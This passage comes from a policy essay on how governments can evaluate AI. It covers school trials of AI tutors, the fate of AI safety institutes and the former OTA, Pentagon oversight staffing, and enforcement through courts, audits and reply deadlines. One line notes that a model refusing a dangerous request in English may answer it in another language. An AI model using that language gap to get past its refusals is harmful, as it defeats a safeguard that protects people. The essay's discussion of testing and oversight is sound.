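The Swedish researchers could assign women individually, but an education ministry usually has to assign whole schools, because pupils in one class share lessons, teachers and tips about chatbots. This makes a trial much less sensitive than one that assigns the same number of pupils individually.

Suppose researchers test 100 pupils in each of the 120 schools. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, and the correlation within schools, *ρ*, measures how similar. Here it is 0.15, meaning that 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools and the rest between pupils in the same school. The smallest effect that the trial would normally detect is

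*d* = 2.8 × √[ (4 / *J*) × ( *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n* ) ]

where *J* is the number of schools, half of them in each group, and *n* is the number of pupils tested in each school. The 2.8 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. With the ministry's numbers,

*d* = 2.8 × √[ (4 / 120) × (0.15 + 0.85 / 100) ] ≈ 0.20

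The result is in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 would move a median pupil from above 50 percent of pupils to above about 58 percent. A cheap tutor with half that effect could still be worth buying, but the ministry would probably not detect the effect. Because *J* is under a square root, halving the detectable effect to 0.1 takes four times as many schools, or about 480.

Testing more pupils per school hardly helps. Even with thousands of pupils in each school, a trial in 120 schools could not detect an effect much below 0.2. Testing only 20 pupils per school would cut the testing by four-fifths and raise that figure only to 0.22. A press release about "a trial with 12,000 pupils" would be accurate but misleading, since the trial is about as informative as one with 760 unrelated pupils.

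Baseline tests help far more. If earlier scores predict 60 percent of the differences between schools and half of those between pupils in the same school, adjusting for them lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.20 to about 0.13. The ministry would then need about 200 schools instead of 480 to detect an effect of 0.1. The actual gain depends on how well the earlier test predicts the later one, but for most ministries a baseline test would cost less than adding 280 schools.

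The ministry can also copy the Swedish approach to harm by deciding beforehand how large a loss in unaided writing the trial must rule out. If the tutor does no harm, a trial with 120 schools and the same baseline scores has about a 90 percent chance of ruling out a loss greater than 0.15. With a limit of 0.05, that chance falls to about 19 percent.

All these figures assume that pupils in the waiting schools don't use a similar tutor. If a third of pupils in both the early and the waiting schools would use one at home without the school providing it, the difference between the groups shrinks by about a third, and an effect of 0.2 would look like 0.13. Researchers should therefore ask every pupil about home use.

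### When every school has the tutor

The trial can measure the tutor's effect only while some schools are still waiting to use it. Suppose each year of use lowers pupils' unaided writing scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the waiting schools start one year after the others.

| End of year | Early schools | Waiting schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
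| 3 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

By the fifth year, the early pupils write considerably worse than they would have without the tutor, but the two groups still differ by only 0.06, too little for this trial to detect. The comparison can also mislead if the whole effect appears in the first year of use and then stays constant. The difference then disappears once the waiting schools have used the tutor for a year, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the harm has gone away.

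A longer wait makes the effect easier to detect. If the second group starts after three years, the difference between the groups will have reached 0.18 by then, and a trial with good baseline scores would probably detect it. Alternatively, the ministry could let 90 schools start and ask 30 to wait five years. That trial could detect an effect of about 0.15, and the difference would be 0.30 by the end. The real margin between the two figures would be smaller, because baseline scores predict less well after five years and some pupils will have moved away.

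Few head teachers will want to wait five years for a tool the minister has praised. The ministry could offer the waiting schools something unlikely to affect the results, such as building repairs. If it pays for human tutors instead, the trial will compare AI with human tutoring, which is a different and perhaps more useful comparison. The ministry should also promise to end the wait early if the AI tutor turns out to be clearly beneficial.

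### Promoting a technology and judging it

A ministry can spoil a good trial by starting the second group of schools before the results from the first are known. Suppose the early schools start in September 2027 and their pupils take the final tests in June 2028. Marking and analysis last until October. If the waiting schools are due to start in September 2028, officials have to order their licences that spring, before the final tests, and the tutor will be in all 120 schools before anyone knows whether it works. Starting the second group in September 2029 lets officials see the results first and gives researchers a second year of comparison.

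The Pentagon has a similar problem on a larger scale. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave it and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Yet the assessments of major AI systems that Congress required in the same defence act are not due until January 2028. An earlier memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth includes the phrase "speed wins", so officials know that their superiors consider adoption more urgent than assessment.

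Basumallik and colleagues want the section 1534 task force to plan how to judge when an experiment is ready to leave a sandbox, and then move successful ones quickly into use. That would be an improvement if the task force writes the criteria for readiness before it sees the experiment. It should also plan how to end experiments that fail, because a list of successes would not show how many experiments were tried.

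European sandbox authorities also have to both supervise tests and support innovation. They may suspend a test when they cannot reduce a serious risk, but Article 57 requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". Officials who chose a company and advised it for a year may also find it hard to write that its product failed. Marcelin warns that developers might deliberately choose less strict sandboxes, which would give authorities another reason to be lenient. Other regulators must take exit reports "positively into account", but the Commission's draft makes clear that leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval.

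There are good arguments for expanding early. If the tutor works, pupils without it miss out for every year of waiting, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the results arrive. When a tool is cheap, easy to remove and unlikely to do lasting harm, a ministry can reasonably expand it on early evidence and keep measuring. These arguments are much weaker for a tutor that may change how eleven-year-olds learn to write, especially if schools have to rebuild their courses around it.

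The contract can make it easier to wait for the results. The ministry could buy licences for the first 60 schools, with an option to buy the rest at a fixed price until three months after the results are due. The supplier would charge for the option, but the ministry could wait without losing a good price. The finance ministry could hold back the money for expansion until the researchers publish. A minister who wanted to go ahead sooner would have to ask for the money openly and explain why the decision could not wait.

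## Choosing who does the work and checking that it is done

A ministry that has spent three years promoting an AI tutor should not be the only judge of it, so the legislature has to decide which public body does the research. There are four usual candidates. An AI safety institute tests advanced models and studies their risks. A research council gives grants to scientists, mostly at universities. A parliamentary technology assessment office explains new technology to legislators. A ministry can use its own analysts or hire a contractor.

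| Home | Access to models | Independence | Staying power | Range of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | The best of the four, but usually by agreement with companies | Weak if it is part of a ministry | Weak without a law of its own | Mostly dangerous abilities and security |
| Research council | Mostly products that anyone can buy | Strong in choosing projects | Fairly strong, though the yearly budget can shrink | Wide, but limited to what researchers propose |
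| Parliamentary office | Little | Free of ministers, but exposed to party politics | Weak if a single vote can end its funding | Wide, but it reviews evidence more often than it collects any |
| Ministry | Whatever it buys or regulates | The weakest | The ministry lasts, but the programme may not | Its own policy field |

A state with enough money should divide the work. A safety institute has the engineers and security clearances to test a model before release, but it would be poorly suited to interviewing 5,000 families. A research council can fund that cohort study and let peer reviewers choose the scientists. The national statistical office is often better placed than a ministry to take yearly measurements, because in many countries its chief decides on methods and publication dates without asking a minister. The parliamentary office can then explain the results to legislators and tell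 them when a minister's reply avoids the point.

A small state that can fund only one institution for this work should probably choose its research council or statistical office, since it can use other countries' tests of models.

### The British and American institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the ministry that now also promotes AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. Later that year its researchers published an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants on how chatbots change political opinions.

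No act of Parliament created the British institute. Ministers said in 2024 that they would make it an independent body by law, but they had not introduced a bill by the time they renamed it. A body without its own statute depends on ministers to keep it open and on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The institute has done well under this arrangement, mainly because successive ministers have wanted it to succeed.

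The American institute has fared worse. The Biden administration created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security, foreign models and voluntary standards. In September 2026 the president signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

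CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and dismissed that director within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre published several evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 but then stopped publishing, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

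In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress its findings. The critics have the better argument as long as the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders can't compare its results with what the White House announces.

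The centre is also no longer the only body assigned to test models. An executive order of June 2026 told the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that the order relies on existing funds and that companies may decline to take part. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results.

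In the Atlantic Council commentary *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues warn that a second testing track could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with. One of them, Steven Tiell, adds that Congress and the operators of hospitals and power grids will have to act on assessments they can't verify. So even the institution with the best access to models may be able to tell the public very little of what it learns.

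Unless Congress writes the centre into law, a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or dissolve it. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost.

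### A law without an office

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to give legislators their own advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. It had about 140 staff, cost about $22 million a year by the time it closed, and produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Most reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

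In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own budget before other budgets, and it ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed that September. Critics had complained that the office's studies took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical work on missile defence.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed 31 years ago, but Congress never repealed the law that created it and could reopen it by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to reopen it, but Congress did not approve the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, expanded its own technology assessment team that year instead.

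A bill that writes the American AI centre into law would therefore solve only part of its problem. The OTA had a statute, a bipartisan board and two decades of respected work, but none of these saved it when it lost one budget vote. A legislature that wants such an office to last could fund it for several years at a time and schedule renewals so that no new majority has to decide on funding in its first few months. It could also ask for shorter reports. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which dates from 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages, which a legislator can use in the week of a vote.

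### What small states can borrow

Ten governments, including Kenya's and Singapore's, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and run joint tests. In one exercise led by Singapore, they tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. This was useful to Kenya because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

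A small member can learn from this how to run a test and can train two or three people by having them work beside larger teams. The network does not give small members access to unreleased models, which companies mostly reserve for the institutes of large states. Most countries are not members. The World Internet Conference wants more countries to have evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies, which would help those outside the network most.

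The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. The panel is to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. A ministry with one AI specialist can't read thousands of papers, so a free summary saves it a lot of work. Scientists from small states can also be members, which gives those states some influence over the questions the panel examines.

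A small state could reasonably send one official to the network's meetings, have a university check which of the panel's findings might apply locally, and spend the rest of its budget on its own measurements.

### Six checks

Governments are better at founding bodies than at showing what those bodies do. In its comparison of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. An outsider can judge a particular mandate with six checks:

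1. **Set up on time.** The body exists and has met or started work by the date in the mandate.
2. **Funded.** Somebody has released money for this task. Permission to spend doesn't count.
3. **Staffed.** People fill the authorised posts on a given day.
4. **Delivered.** The study or report exists and covers what the mandate asked for.
5. **Published.** The public can read it, apart from exceptions listed in advance.
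6. **Answered.** The government has replied to the findings in writing.

These checks cover what the government did after making a promise, whereas the earlier test of five features covers the promise's wording. They also give early warning of delays. For example, a report due in 2030 is likely to be late if posts are empty in 2027.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to keep its AI systems safe and trustworthy while adopting them quickly, so it is a mandate for controlled use. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks for different parts of the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on progress that October.

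In 2023 the department authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, for the division that runs the programme. Only three were filled in February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the audit, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each person in the division. That ratio exaggerates the problem because the armed services do most of the work themselves, but they rely on the division for guidance.

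The council that was supposed to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department told the auditors that during those months they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, so no rule sets how often it must meet. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete.

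GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Ten cases can't represent all 378, and GAO warned against generalising from them, but the respondents gave these answers knowing that auditors would read them.

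The parent AI office lost rank during the same period. It reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to an under secretary. Its acting deputy chief, Andrew Mapes, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work much faster. That may be true of delivering AI tools, but the move does not help the oversight division, which has seven empty posts.

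Even an office created by statute can suffer the same way. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The redraft of section 1535 assigned that office an eight-year study. A careful drafter would now set a minimum number of staff for the study, or give it to a body outside the department.

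### The American climate assessment

The climate assessment is probably the best precedent for a lasting duty to study long-term effects. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the federal government to report to the president and Congress at least every four years on how global change affects farming, health, water, energy and society, and to project trends 25 to 100 years ahead. The duty has applied under every president since, including some who did not want it.

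The government has rarely kept to the four-year interval. It published the five numbered assessments in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2018 and 2023, so each took more than four years, though the first volume of the fourth came out in 2017. The longest delay was to the second assessment, which was due in 2004. The administration of George W. Bush planned 21 separate reports in its place, and three environmental groups sued in November 2006. In August 2007 a federal judge in California rejected the argument that officials could choose their own timing and ordered an assessment by 31 May 2008. The government delivered an assessment on 29 May, about three and a half years after the legal deadline.

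In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the sixth assessment, saying it was reconsidering the scope. It had already cancelled the contract that supplied much of the programme's staff, and that summer it took the programme's website offline. Some of the volunteers have continued the work outside government, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). Their work may be good science, but no agency has to consider it.

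The official assessment has not been formally ended. Rotter (2026) says in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment* that the administration has hired a sceptic to run it. Rotter, who writes for a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, welcomes the appointment as a "stress test". There is also a proposal to revise the fifth assessment. Former leaders of the programme replied in September 2026 by defending how scientists had prepared the assessment, in *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (Climate.us, 2026).

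| Check | Pentagon's responsible-AI work | Sixth climate assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Set up on time | Partly: the council dates from 2021 but stopped meeting for months | Partly: authors had started before the government dismissed them |
| Funded | Unclear: ten authorised posts, but no separate sum visible | Doubtful: the main support contract ended in 2025 |
| Staffed | No: three of ten posts filled | Doubtful: a new head, but no public replacement for the authors |
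| Delivered | Partly: 29 of 64 tasks incomplete | Not yet due: four years after the fifth is November 2027 |
| Published | Partly: the plan is public, but auditors had to reveal the progress | Not yet due, and the programme's old website is gone |
| Answered | Partly: the Pentagon agreed with the auditors by email | The law requires no answer |

Neither mandate has failed completely, and formally neither government body has missed a final deadline. The clearest warning in both cases is in the third row. Anyone who waited for the sign in the fourth row would learn of the trouble with the climate assessment two and a half years after its authors lost their roles.

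### What courts, auditors, legislatures and the press can enforce

A court can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires by a specific date. The judge in 2007 could do so because the act required a specific report at a set interval. In 2004 the US Supreme Court had limited such orders to discrete actions that an agency must take, so a judge could not have enforced a duty to "support research" in the same way. The plaintiff must also have the right to sue, and judges generally expect the plaintiff to show that the missing report harms them in particular. A legislature can make this easier by stating in the law that any university, union or resident may sue over a missed deadline.

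Courts are slow, and they leave a report's content mostly to officials. If the sixth assessment has not appeared by November 2027 and a new case takes 18 months, as the last one did, the report will arrive around May 2029, under the next president. Officials could also meet the deadline with a thin or slanted report, and a challenge to its quality would be far harder to win than a challenge to a missed deadline.

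Litigants can also challenge the closure of a research body directly. In August 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund sued to stop the Trump administration from closing the National Center for Atmospheric Research, arguing that the administration lacks the authority to do so (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). The group calls the move "politically motivated" (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). A win could keep the centre open, but scientists who have found other jobs by then may not come back.

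Auditors can see payrolls, minutes and internal plans that courts rarely ask for and journalists rarely get, but they can't order anyone to act. GAO recommended that the Pentagon improve its AI strategy, and closed the recommendation as implemented after the department issued a new strategy in 2023. GAO's December 2023 recommendation that the department assign someone to define and identify its AI workforce remains open. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* AI services and governance (2024) found that the office was overdue with an implementation plan and an AI policy. The inspector general closed one recommendation once the office produced a plan. Audits seem to work best when producing a document is enough to satisfy the recommendation, much as the Wilson Center found with the AI action plan.

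Audits also take time. GAO worked on the responsible-AI audit from September 2024 to October 2026, so Congress could not read that the council had stopped meeting until after it had started again. An agency could shorten the delay by publishing the number of filled posts every three months.

A legislature has the strongest tools, because it controls money and can summon ministers. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over some overdue reports and video of strikes on boats. Such a penalty does not harm the public, whereas cutting the research budget would damage the study because of the minister's delay. But a majority that supports the government may not want to embarrass it. Some members asked in August why the American AI centre had stopped publishing, and it had not resumed by early November.

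Journalists cannot compel anyone to act, although they can demand documents under freedom-of-information laws. Their advantage is speed. The Associated Press learned of the AI centre's informal reporting line within weeks, from anonymous former officials. Reporters depend on such sources when a mandate sets no public deadlines, whereas a local newspaper can check whether a public deadline was met the morning after it passes.

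### Reply deadlines and triggers

These measures enforce the delivery of findings, but a minister may still ignore them. A fixed deadline for replying helps. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every summer on the government's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must respond by 15 October. They often reject the committee's advice, but they have to do so publicly.

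American agencies have a general version of this duty. Within 180 days of a GAO report, the head of the agency must tell Congress what it has done about the recommendations. The deadline for the responsible-AI audit is 12 April 2027. The Pentagon's emailed agreement will matter only if its letter to Congress reports that it has hired people and signed a charter.

Some findings need a faster response than a letter. A preset trigger is a rule, written before the data arrive, that a particular measurement will lead to a specified action unless the minister publicly overrides it. American unemployment insurance already works this way. When the share of insured workers drawing benefits in a state reaches 5 percent and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the two previous years, unemployed people there can receive extra weeks of benefit without any politician first having to acknowledge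 a recession.

A government could apply the same idea to pupils' writing. Suppose the statistical office tests 25 pupils in each of 200 schools every year, drawing new schools each time, and ministers promise to sign no new contracts for AI tutors for six months if scores without AI fall too far below the first year's. If pupils in the same school resemble each other as much as in the earlier example, the typical sampling error of one year's average is

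√[ (0.15 + 0.85 / 25) / 200 ] ≈ 0.030

standard deviations, and for the difference between two years it is about 0.043. With the trigger at a fall of 0.05, luck alone would set it off about 12 percent of the time in any given year. At 0.10 the chance is only 1 percent, but a true fall of exactly 0.10 would then go unnoticed half the time. The ministry can use both levels, so that the smaller fall requires a written explanation within 60 days and the larger one stops new contracts.

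The trigger would not show that AI caused the fall, since a teachers' strike could also cause one. The six months are for finding the cause, so the automatic action should be a pause that is easy to reverse rather than a ban. The statistical office should also calculate the result, because a ministry that calculates its own may be tempted to adjust it.

The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds for new models before deployment and keeping the means to take over from a system, reduce its functions, roll it back or shut it down. A threshold cannot be enforced without those means, so an agency that promises to stop using a model when it fails a safety test needs staff who can still do the work without it.

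### The objection about paperwork

Officials complain, with some reason, that every such duty produces another report. The number of reports that the Pentagon must send Congress rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites a 2023 GAO finding that just identifying the requirements and assigning them to the right teams could take three to six months. The article also describes a short-staffed team that used an AI tool on a required report. According to a senior official, the team returned a week later and called the result "the best report we’ve written in the past five years".

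That story can support either side. If a machine can write the report in a week, the burden is smaller than officials say. But when a report is fluent, readers may not notice that nobody did the work it describes, and a division with three staff and seven vacancies should not spend its time writing about the vacancies.

Legislators should ask for shorter reports with more records. The six checks need a date, a sum, a headcount and three links, all of which an office should already have and can fit on one page. Legislators can require that page every three months and a full report every two years. They can name the committee that will read the report and end the requirement after six years unless that committee asks to keep it. The US Congress took a similar approach in 1995, passing a law that ended many recurring reports unless Congress chose to renew them.

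The measurements should continue even if the report does not. If a committee loses interest in 2033 and drops the report, the statistical office should still test the same writing skill that autumn, because a later committee can commission a new report from old data.
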